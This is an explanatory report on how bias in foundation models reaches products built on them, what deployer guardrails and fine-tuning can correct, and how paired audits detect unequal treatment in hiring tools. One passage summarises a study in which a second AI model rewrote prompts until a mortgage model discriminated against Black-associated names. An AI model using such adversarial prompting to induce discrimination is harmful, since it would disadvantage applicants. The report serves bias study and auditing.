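# Bias inherited from foundation models: what a deployer's guardrails can correct, and how such bias is detected and reported

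## Who controls what when a product runs on another company's model

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, on which other companies build products. Developing a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most companies that sell a chatbot, a drafting tool or a screening service don't try to develop their own. They pay to use a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or they download one that its maker has released.

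The model developer is the company that trains the model and controls its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. The deployer is the company that uses someone else's model in a product or a decision. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses the two terms in the same way, but usage varies. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, a "developer" is a customer who builds on the model, which this report calls a deployer.

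A deployer that uses another company's model inherits any bias left by its training. The deployer had no say in that training and usually cannot redo it. It can add guardrails, which are controls around the model that work without changing its weights, such as a filter on the answers, a rule that blocks certain topics, or a standing instruction to treat people fairly. It can also ask customers to report biased answers that get through. How much bias these measures correct depends on which parts of the product the deployer controls and on the kind of bias.

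In a hypothetical example, a recruitment-software company builds a hiring assistant on a foundation model that it reaches over the internet, and sells the assistant to employers. A recruiter at one employer uploads a CV and asks whether the applicant deserves an interview. The assistant returns a short written assessment and a recommendation to interview, hold or reject the applicant. The software company is the deployer and the recruiter is the user. The model developer may not know that anyone is screening job applicants with its model.

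EU law uses different terms for these roles. Under the AI Act, a company that builds an AI system on a model, its own or another's, is a "downstream provider", and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system under its authority (the Act's text as amended in July 2026 appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The recruitment-software company would therefore be the downstream provider, and the employer would be the deployer.

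### The path of one request

The request starts with the recruiter's message, which consists of the CV and the question. The recruiter decides what goes into the message, but the deployer's software can change or reject it before it reaches the model. The software could delete the applicant's name or reject a file that includes a photograph.

To this message the software attaches a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's words. The deployer writes it. For the hiring assistant it might require an assessment against the job description, a limit of 150 words and a recommendation at the end. The recruiter normally never sees this text, and the deployer may not see everything that sits above it. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, describe a stack of such prompts: the model developer lays down a foundation, deployers append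 their own instructions, and each party sees only what it wrote itself. (The same study found that system prompts can themselves introduce bias.)

OpenAI's published ranking of instructions indicates how much weight a deployer's instructions carry. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System-level rules, which only OpenAI can supply, come second. The deployer's instructions come third and the user's fourth, followed by guidelines that context alone can displace. OpenAI may also add its own system messages to a request without the deployer's knowledge. The deployer still has wide latitude. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the fixed rules deal mostly with catastrophic risks, physical harm and illegality, while tone, format and even point of view are defaults that a customer can change.

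However, a model may not always follow its system prompt. It learns in training to follow the ranking of instructions, but does so imperfectly. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match its published specification. Even a high-priority instruction, such as one to ignore an applicant's sex, may therefore fail, and the deployer has to test whether it works.

The software may then fetch documents to go with the request, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Here they would be the job description, the employer's criteria for the post and perhaps notes on people who did well in it before. Under OpenAI's ranking, such text has no authority as an instruction unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some, but the information in it can still shape the answer a good deal. The deployer and its customer control the document store, so they can remove slanted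 documents, one source of bias, without anyone's help.

The deployer's control ends once all of this text reaches the model. The model developer chose the training data, set the weights, and decides when to alter or retire the model. In *Deprecations*, its list of models being retired, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but says preview models may get as little as two weeks. On June 11, 2026, the company told customers that it would shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11. A software company that had tested its hiring assistant on that version has to test again on the replacement, because a different model may treat applicants differently.

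The developer announces a model's retirement in advance but can update the model without notice. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) notes that these silent updates can make an earlier output impossible to reproduce. Some models also generate a hidden chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI may withhold it from customers or release only a summary. If the assistant recommends "hold", the deployer may have no record of the steps that led to that recommendation.

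The model's answer returns to the deployer's software, which can run it through an output filter. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and it passes, blocks or rewrites the answer before the user sees it. Cloud companies sell ready-made filters. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes the settings customers choose: how sensitive the filter should be in each content category, which topics to deny, and which words to block or personal details to catch. The customer also chooses what happens when a guardrail is triggered, such as putting a disclaimer before the answer or withholding it. The deployer makes all these choices, even when the filter is itself another company's model.

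Whatever passes the filter reaches the recruiter, who can follow the recommendation or ignore it. The deployer can design this step too, for example by requiring a person to confirm each rejection. AWS describes human review as the slowest check and the one that gives the greatest confidence. It advises companies to reserve it for the most critical responses, which would seem to include those that affect who gets a job interview.

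### Renting the model or holding the weights

The path above assumes that the deployer reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The alternatives give the deployer more control over the model itself, though rarely over its training.

| Access | What the deployer can change in the model | What stays with the model developer |
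|---|---|---|
| API | Nothing | Weights, training data, updates, retirement date |
| API with fine-tuning | The weights, indirectly, by supplying examples | The choice of models on offer, the training run, checks on the result |
| Downloaded weights | Any of the weights, and the choice of version | The original training data and methods, unless it publishes them |
| Weights, data and code | Everything, up to a complete retraining at the deployer's own cost | Licence terms, if there are any |

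With plain API access, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) puts it, the customer observes the output for a given input and sometimes the probability the model assigned to it, but none of the internal workings. The deployer does hold a good deal of evidence about its own product, including logs, system prompts, the document store and configuration settings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this "grey-box" access and consider it the most common position for a company investigating an AI incident. (Elsewhere the term can mean partial access to the model's internals, which is more than most API customers get.)

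They illustrate the limits with an invented case, a financial advisory firm whose assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can match logs to prompts and replay requests through the components it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. The software company and the model developer would divide an investigation of the hiring assistant in the same way. The software company could use its logs to establish that recommendations differ between groups, and could change its prompt and documents to see whether those were to blame. Only the model developer could trace the difference to something in the training.

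An API customer can alter a model's weights only indirectly, through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads at least ten prompts with the answers it wants, and OpenAI trains the model on them, runs safety checks, and can block the result from deployment. OpenAI is phasing out the service. Organisations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

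Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud lets customers tune its models, and one of its methods updates only a small subset of the parameters. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from 2024. A deployer that wants to fine-tune may therefore have fewer and older models to choose from than a deployer that only sends prompts.

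A deployer that downloads a model's weights gains more control but loses the developer's upkeep. It can run the model on its own computers, retrain it, study its internal activity, and keep one version for as long as it likes. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, update safeguards and withdraw access, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that it loses these powers over downloaded copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that companies building on downloaded models inherit their flaws and receive no fix unless they install it. If the developer corrected a bias in its hosted model, every API customer could have the correction at once, while a software company running last year's download would have to notice the new version, obtain it and switch.

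Having the weights also does not give the deployer control over what the model originally learned from. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that rebuilding a model with a different data mixture or training objective takes materials and recipes that the developer may never have released. The deployer can train the downloaded model further to counteract what it has already learned. But even finding where to intervene is hard, because the networks are so complicated that access to their internals does not readily explain their output.

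The developer decides on commercial grounds which kind of access a deployer gets. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites Meta, which made its Llama models widely available for download but in 2026 introduced Muse Spark without releasing the weights. OpenAI kept its flagship models closed but also released the downloadable gpt-oss models.

### Biased content and unequal treatment

Suppose the hiring assistant writes that an applicant, as the mother of small children, will probably struggle with the travel. This is biased content, meaning a single output that states, endorses or reinforces a prejudice or stereotype. The recruiter can see the fault by reading the sentence, and a filter could catch it.

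Now suppose the assistant never writes anything of the kind. Two applicants submit equivalent CVs under names that suggest different ethnic groups. The assistant writes that one has solid payroll experience, communicates clearly and could use more practice managing people, and it recommends an interview. It writes much the same about the other, just as politely, but recommends a hold. Either recommendation is defensible for a borderline applicant, and a single pair could differ by chance. But over a year of applications, the assistant recommends people from one group more often than equally qualified people from the other. This is unequal treatment, a difference in outputs between groups that appears only when someone compares many outputs.

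Neumann and colleagues draw a common distinction between representational bias, where outputs reflect or reinforce stereotypes, and allocative bias, where they lead to an unequal distribution of resources. The assistant's remark about the mother is representational, and its skewed recommendations are allocative. These categories don't always match "biased content" and "unequal treatment", because they classify bias by the harm it does rather than by the evidence needed to see it. If a model describes one group slightly less warmly than another, the harm is representational, but it can't be seen in any single description. Neumann and colleagues had to compare the sentiment of descriptions across many groups to measure it.

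Many of a deployer's guardrails examine one answer at a time, so they can miss bias that shows only when answers are compared. Some of the developer's own checks have the same limitation. OpenAI tests fine-tuned models in 13 safety categories, including hate, harassment and self-harm. Every category describes a kind of content, and none covers differences between the answers that different groups receive. A fine-tuned hiring model that consistently favors one group could pass in all 13 categories, because each of its assessments would be inoffensive.

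Catching the offensive sentence may not be enough either. If the output filter deletes the remark about the mother but passes the "hold" that came with it, the applicant still gets the same result.

Some controls outside the model, such as a system prompt or a rule that strips names from CVs, apply to every request, not only to those that produce a bad answer. They might make recommendations more equal without anyone having to spot a bad one, but they might also have no effect or make the inequality worse. The deployer can find out only by comparing results across groups. The question is whether a control outside the model can correct prejudiced sentences, unequal recommendations, or both.

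## Where the bias comes from and how much reaches the product

The hiring assistant's unequal recommendations could come from the model, which may have learned from web text to associate certain names with certain jobs. The software company may also have caused the problem itself, with a sentence in the system prompt or a folder of notes on past hires. If the company misjudges the cause, it may put a guardrail in the wrong place.

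Calling the recommendations biased also implies a standard. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Bias to Positionality* that bias is always relative to something, even when the comparison is unstated. A law or a protected attribute can supply the standard for decisions about people, but much open-ended writing has none. For the hiring assistant, the standard is that equally qualified applicants should have the same chance of an interview. The essay also describes a model's outlook as forming in layers, from the training text through tuning and the system prompt to the live conversation. A search for the cause of the bias can follow that order.

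### The training text

In pre-training, the first stage of development, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. To predict well, it has to learn which words tend to appear together. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", a model that reproduces the imbalance will predict more accurately than one that doesn't. The association can form even if no single sentence in the text is prejudiced.

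Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this link in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, using OLMo 2 and Pythia, two open model families with published training data and saved versions from each stage of training. In each pair of test sentences, one states a stereotype (Italy is full of lazy people) and the other reverses it (diligent people). The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotype the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

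They then measured how strongly the training text linked the words in each pair, using pointwise mutual information, log [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))], which is positive when words a and b appear together more often than by chance. Where the text favoured the stereotyped wording, the model tended to favour it too. This correlation was absent at the start of training and significant from step 2,000 onwards. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the bias score rose fastest during the first 7% of pre-training, as the model acquired basic language skills, and then stayed roughly level.

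In the hiring assistant, such an association could produce biased content, for example if the assistant calls an unnamed nurse "she". It could also cause unequal treatment by slightly lowering the assistant's estimate of one group's suitability.

### Filtering that text

Developers leave out some of the text they collect. They drop whole sources and use classifiers to keep the documents that look most useful. This can introduce bias if the filter removes more harmless text about one group than about another. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, trained a toxicity classifier that flagged the word "gay" on its own, without any context. A developer that cleaned its training text with such a classifier would throw away ordinary writing about gay people, and the model's descriptions of them might become thinner or more stereotyped. (The section on when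 guardrails treat groups unequally returns to these filters.)

Filtering can also reduce bias, but the effects are hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their training data. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top 10% of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised one benchmark's bias score by 3.7 percentage points for one body of text and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

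Some of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues looked at ten models trained on identical data from different random starting points. The overall score on that benchmark varied by about 4 points across the models, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. A developer's statement that it filtered its data therefore gives a deployer little idea of which biases remain.

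### Human preference training

After pre-training, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer when they compare several. This training also passes on the raters' own tastes and blind spots. Developers use the same stage to discourage prejudiced answers, but some studies have found that some tuned models overcorrect, so a product might favour a group that the training text disparages.

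The underlying associations seem to change little. Yahia and colleagues compared three models before and after this stage. The average preference for stereotyped sentences about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. For race, this preference fell slightly in all three. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also points to pre-training as the main origin of cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement), although its experiments on random variation covered only two base models.

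*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025), a study from Apple, used sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two occupations. It measured how much changing "he" to "she" altered the model's choice of occupation, with 0% meaning no effect. Instruction tuning lowered the average from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B, but only from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon 40B. Occupations that leaned male or female before tuning leaned the same way afterwards, with correlations of 0.98 or more.

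These results mostly concern the probabilities that a model assigns to words, but a customer sees only its answers. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England found that a model's answers can show no bias even when its internal representations do. They gave tuned models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a Black or a White person. Approval rates showed no racial gap, but the difference between the two groups' representations inside the models grew from layer to layer.

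To test whether this hidden difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the model's internal activity while the model processed an application. At sensitive layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions in some tests. It worked far better in one racial direction than in the other, and the more effective direction differed between Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. The multiples ranged from 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups, so the experiment shows what the hidden information can do when strongly amplified, which may be far from what it does in normal use.

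Two other tests are closer to what a deployer might do. In one, a second AI model repeatedly rewrote the prompt, without explicitly requesting biased decisions, until the mortgage model disadvantaged applicants with Black-associated names. In the other, fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer produced consistent bias. A foundation model that passes the developer's fairness tests could therefore become unfair inside a product.

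### What the deployer adds

One careless sentence in the system prompt can affect every applicant. If the software company tells the assistant to look for people who will suit "a young, energetic team", older applicants may get more holds, even if no assessment mentions age.

Retrieved documents can have a similar effect. Suppose the employer's notes on successful staff describe mostly men from two universities. The assistant may treat being male or having attended those universities as a sign of quality and recommend applicants who share these traits. Its assessments might praise them as a "strong match with existing performers".

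A deployer can also put worked examples in the prompt to show the answers it wants. Sivakumar and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B. Without examples, the pronoun changed the choice of occupation by 27.8% on average. A hundred examples that followed gender stereotypes raised this to 30.6%, and a hundred that contradicted them lowered it to 20.6%. Drawing more of the contradicting examples from the occupations with the worst bias lowered it to 15.1%. The pattern across occupations still closely matched the model's original one, with a correlation of 0.91.

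The wording of the task affects bias because it determines how much the model has to guess. The same model's average bias was 7.3% when the sentence made clear which occupation the pronoun referred to, and 48.7% when either occupation was possible. By analogy, "Does this applicant deserve an interview?" probably leaves more room for bias than "Does this CV show three years of payroll experience?"

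### Whether inherited bias survives fine-tuning

Two studies of image models seem to disagree about whether a deployer can correct inherited bias by fine-tuning its model.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, deliberately biased a model by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in its large training set, so that it would associate the square with dogs. They then adapted the model to new tasks using training images without squares, but adding a square to a test image still caused errors. Retraining all of the model's layers, rather than only the last one, weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

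Next they tried to remove the bias by scattering squares at random through the new training images, so that a square no longer predicted anything. This fully removed the bias when they retrained every layer, but not when they retrained only the last one. They found a similar problem with a more natural bias. A model that had learned to associate men with old faces and women with young ones kept doing so after they retrained its last layer on a balanced set.

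Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, retrained every layer and were more optimistic. They built one model that encoded gender strongly and three that encoded it less, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 photographs to detect attributes such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in false positives, such as detecting eye bags that weren't there. The model that encoded gender most strongly was more biased than the others on four of 11 attributes.

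Modest changes to the fine-tuning data could correct this. In one case, Wang and Russakovsky changed the gender mix for an attribute from 20% to 30%, which cut the bias almost in half while keeping performance just as high. More data also helped, and the choice of starting model stopped mattering at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

Wang and Russakovsky think the studies differ mainly because Salman and colleagues froze most layers in some experiments. The content of the new data matters too, since the yellow-square bias partly survived even full retraining when the new images had no squares. Salman and colleagues explain why with a simple linear classifier. Each training example x, with label y, changes the weights w by a multiple of

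(σ(w·x) − y) x,

where σ turns the score w·x into a probability. The change always points along x, so training cannot alter the weight on a feature that no example contains. If the squares never appear, their influence stays where pre-training left it.

The formula is exact only for the simple classifier, but it suggests that fine-tuning on CVs without names may do little to change how names affect the hiring company's model when they appear later. Fine-tuning on examples in which the names vary but the correct recommendation stays the same would address the problem more directly.

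Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model released in 2019, to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Beforehand, they altered the model's bias by removing biased directions from its word representations, adding noise or skipping pre-training. In most cases, these changes barely affected the bias after fine-tuning. At every level of correction, the occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon correctly from a biography with "he" as from one with "she".

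Bias in the fine-tuning data explained much more. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in women's relative chance of correct classification. Yet when Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies, the bias stayed almost the same. They had already deleted the pronouns from the text, but words such as "mother" still indicated gender, and the model had learned associations with those words during pre-training.

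Correcting a model's bias before fine-tuning it for a task can sometimes reduce bias in the fine-tuned model. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports this effect when the correction was itself a round of fine-tuning with an objective that penalised bias. The tests covered four tasks, including hate-speech detection and predicting occupations from biographies.

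The findings are compatible if bias after fine-tuning depends on how many weights can change, how many new examples there are, and whether those examples contradict the old association. Even so, a deployer can't assume that fine-tuning will reduce bias. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added parameters, to bring models' answers closer to those of people from particular cultural groups. For the five groups that each model matched worst, fine-tuning reduced the mismatch by an average of 16.8% in Bielik-11B. In Qwen3-4B, the mismatch grew for four of the five groups, and the average change across all five was a 13.9% increase, which was not statistically significant.

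All of these corrections change the model's weights, so a deployer that can only send prompts cannot use them. Sivakumar and colleagues kept the weights fixed, which makes their evidence more relevant to that deployer. Across four models, the biases in the models' raw predictions closely matched those in their answers to multiple-choice prompts, with correlations of at least 0.94. In similar tests on other characteristics, the correlations were strong for age and socioeconomic status, and moderate for nationality, religion and sexual orientation.

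These correlations describe the pattern of bias, but its size can change. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% in raw predictions to 9.9% with a plain prompt, while occupations tended to keep the same male or female lean. So a deployer can inherit the direction of a bias but have some influence over how much of it reaches users.

### Bias from the system prompt

Neumann and colleagues tested whether a deployer's instructions can create differences of their own. They used six commercial models, one smaller and one larger from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and drew up a list of 50 groups defined by ethnicity, politics, religion, union membership, health, and sex or sexual orientation.

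The prompts for each model came in five versions. The control included no information about the user. Two versions named the user's group, either in the system prompt or in the user's message ("I am" followed by the group). The other two only hinted at the group through likes, habits and values, again in either the system prompt or the user's message.

In the first experiment, the models wrote 200-word descriptions of all 50 groups for each kind of user, and a classifier scored how negative each description was. For each group described, Neumann and colleagues calculated the gap between the most and least negative scores across users, then averaged these gaps. The table gives the average gap when the system prompt named the user's group, minus the average gap when the user named it.

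| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

The system prompt produced the larger gap in five of the six models, and the effect was stronger in each company's larger model. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as propping up economic inequality. For a nationalist, it wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When users gave the same information themselves, its description of centrists was neutral for both.

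The second experiment asked the models to rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants, financial services and disaster response. The user's identity had no bearing on the right order. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, naming the user's group in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the control than naming it in the user's message. In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients and began imitating Black American speech when the system prompt said the user was Black.

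The study's system prompts told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", but its user messages did not. The differences may come partly from that instruction, not only from where the information appeared. The ranking test also measures how much the order changed, but does not establish that any group was disadvantaged.

Either way, the deployer controls the sentence that triggered the change. The stereotypes in the answers presumably came from training, but the product might never have displayed them without that sentence. So it isn't useful to call all of a product's bias inherited, and the deployer can remove some of it by editing its own text.

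### Finding the layer responsible

Neumann and colleagues note that a company often cannot tell whether a bias comes from its own prompt, someone else's or a combination. It can narrow the possibilities by keeping the inputs fixed and changing one layer at a time.

The hiring company would start with a few hundred pairs of CVs that are identical except for a name or another cue to group membership. It would send them to the model with only a one-line task and record how often each group is recommended for an interview. It would then add the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the output filter one at a time, running the same pairs after each addition. Finally, it would replace the model with another company's and keep everything else the same. Answers vary from run to run, so each step needs repeats and a fixed model version.

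Suppose the gap between groups is 1 percentage point with the bare model, 1 with the system prompt, 8 with the documents and 8 with the filter. The documents are then probably the main cause. If the gap is still 7 points with a different model, this is even more likely. The company should also check whether the search fetched the same documents for both CVs in each pair, because a name can affect what a search returns.

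| Result | Likely source | What the deployer can try |
|---|---|---|
| Gap with the bare model | Training, or the wording of the task | Reword the task, then try another model |
| Gap appears with the system prompt | An instruction, or an association that it brings out | Remove sentences one at a time |
| Gap appears with retrieval | The documents, or how the search selects them | Replace or rebalance the documents |
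| Gap appears with the filter | Unequal blocking or rewriting | Compare answers before and after the filter |
| Gap disappears with another model | The original model, or its reaction to the other layers | Switch, after testing the replacement for other biases |
| Gap remains with another model | The shared layers, or a bias common to both models | Repeat the bare-model test on the new model |

Even the bare model may carry hidden instructions from its developer. The layers can also interact. The mortgage models treated both groups alike until someone found a prompt that made them discriminate, so a fair result at the first step doesn't rule out bias in the model. Once the company suspects a layer, it should remove that layer from the finished product and run the pairs again. If the gap remains, something else is contributing to it.

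## How bias in outputs is detected

Biased content, such as the hiring assistant's remark about the mother of small children, is visible in the answer itself, so a company can find it by reading the answers or running a classifier over them. The next section covers how well classifiers do this. Detecting unequal treatment requires an experiment, usually a paired test, in which a tester sends the model two inputs that differ only in a cue to group membership and compares the results.

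Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces it to a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The same experiment is much cheaper to run on a language model, which can assess tens of thousands of applications.

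### Running a paired test

The software company behind the hiring assistant would start by writing CVs or removing identifying details from real ones. The CVs should suit the jobs its customers fill, and many should be borderline. If a CV is so strong that the assistant would recommend anyone who submitted it, comparing two copies under different names won't show whether the name affects the assistant's recommendations.

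Next, the company makes two copies of each CV that differ in one cue, usually the name. Gao and colleagues kept education, employment history, age and gender the same within each pair and drew the names from lists of distinctively Black and White names. A long list is better, because a difference between one Emily and one Lakisha may come from those particular names rather than from race. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 670 to 1,452 different full names for each combination of race and gender.

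The company then sends each copy through the finished product in a separate conversation. If the assistant saw both copies at once, their order could also affect its answers. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on choosing the stronger of two CVs. All four chose correctly more often when the stronger CV came second, and two of them chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first.

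Each copy needs several runs because the model's answers vary. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model pick the most likely word every time, reduces this variation but doesn't guarantee identical answers. Roy and colleagues used that setting and still ran every CV 20 times. Repeats make each CV's score more reliable, but they don't add pairs. A company that sends 100 pairs ten times each will be too confident in the result if it analyses them as 1,000 pairs.

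The company also has to decide beforehand how to score the answers. It might count "interview" as a yes and "hold" and "reject" as a no. If it chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results, it can pick the one that makes the gap look smallest.

### The gap, the ratio and McNemar's test

Suppose the company tests 1,000 pairs of CVs, where one copy has a name associated with group A and the other has a name associated with group B. The assistant recommends 600 of the A copies and 480 of the B copies.

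| | B recommended | B not recommended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A recommended** | 430 | 170 | 600 |
| **A not recommended** | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| **Total** | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

If p_A and p_B are the shares recommended in each group, the rate gap is

p_A − p_B = 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

The rate ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one:

p_B / p_A = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80.

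US employment practice has a rule of thumb for this ratio, the four-fifths rule. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), a selection rate below 80% of the majority group's rate counts as initial evidence of adverse impact, which the employer then has to justify by the needs of the job. The hiring assistant's ratio is exactly 80%, so one fewer recommendation for group B would put it below the threshold.

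Neither number shows whether the difference could be due to chance. McNemar's test does, using only the pairs in which the two copies got different answers. The 430 pairs in which the assistant recommended both copies, and the 350 in which it recommended neither, contain no evidence about which name it preferred. In the remaining 220, b = 170 favoured A and c = 50 favoured B. If the name made no difference, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and about 110 would favour each group. The test statistic measures the departure from an even split:

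χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 120² / 220 ≈ 65.5.

If the name had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, and a value of 65.5 would almost never occur. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 64.4. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 9 to 15 points.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the same two rates came from 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 unrelated applicants in group B, the standard test for comparing two rates would give a statistic of only 29, because differences between the applicants would add noise. The gap could also come from the applicants' qualifications rather than their names.

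Detecting a small gap takes many pairs. With 300 pairs, and the same share of split decisions as in the example, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7.5 points. It would probably miss a gap of 2 points. A few hundred pairs may be enough to identify a badly written system prompt, but a company that finds no significant gap in a test that small can't conclude that its product treats everyone equally.

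Running many tests raises the chance of finding bias where there is none. A company that compares five groups across 20 kinds of job makes 100 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about five would look significant even if the assistant were fair. Researchers therefore set a stricter threshold when they make many comparisons.

### A result for one model only

Gao and colleagues ran the paired test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real entry-level job advertisements in the US and created four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. They gave every model the same instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

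GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model in the audit, returned a yes for White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black candidates. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates and four showed no significant gap. Two of those nine results are not significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of models tested.

| Model | Release | Gap (White minus Black), points | Pairs favouring White candidate | Pairs favouring Black candidate |
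|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.70 | 404 | 571 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

Gao and colleagues tested 13 models for gender bias and found a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku, and the remaining two showed no significant gap.

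The GPT-3.5-turbo result also shows that the choice of metric matters. The model recommended about 91% of all candidates, so the ratio between the two groups' recommendation rates was about 0.98, far above four-fifths. But it rejected roughly 10% of Black candidates and 8% of White ones, so Black candidates were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. An employer whose assistant recommends nearly everyone should also compare rejection rates.

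Names can affect individual answers even when the average gap is near zero. In GPT-5.4-mini, changing the name changed the answer in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), compared with 5.8% in GPT-3.5-turbo. The changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out. Some may be run-to-run variation, but the average doesn't show the harm to a candidate who lost an interview this way.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align later models first pushed the bias past zero and then, as the techniques matured, back towards zero. That is plausible, but the audit included only one model from 2023 and didn't test the cause. Gao and colleagues also switched off hidden reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini, so the result may not hold for a product that leaves it on.

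A deployer can no longer rely on a paired test once the model changes. A software company that tested GPT-3.5-turbo and then moved to GPT-4o-mini would have been wrong about the direction of the bias. If it had added a correction in favour of Black candidates, it might have widened the new model's gap. Keita and colleagues had the same problem when GPT-3.5 was retired before they could include it in their final experiment.

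The hiring company should therefore keep the test's CVs and scoring rules and rerun it whenever the company changes the model, the system prompt or the document store. It also needs to repeat the test on a schedule, because model developers can update a model without notice.

### How wording changes the gap

Most audits vary the candidate and keep the job advertisement the same. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied the advertisement too. They tested six small models that a company can download and run on an ordinary computer. Each model acted as a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate. The candidate's profile stated a gender or a race and almost nothing else.

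The race test used 20 pairs of advertisements for the same jobs. In each pair, one version welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". The table gives the average ratings across the six models.

| Candidate | Inclusive advertisement | "Cultural fit" advertisement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
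| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

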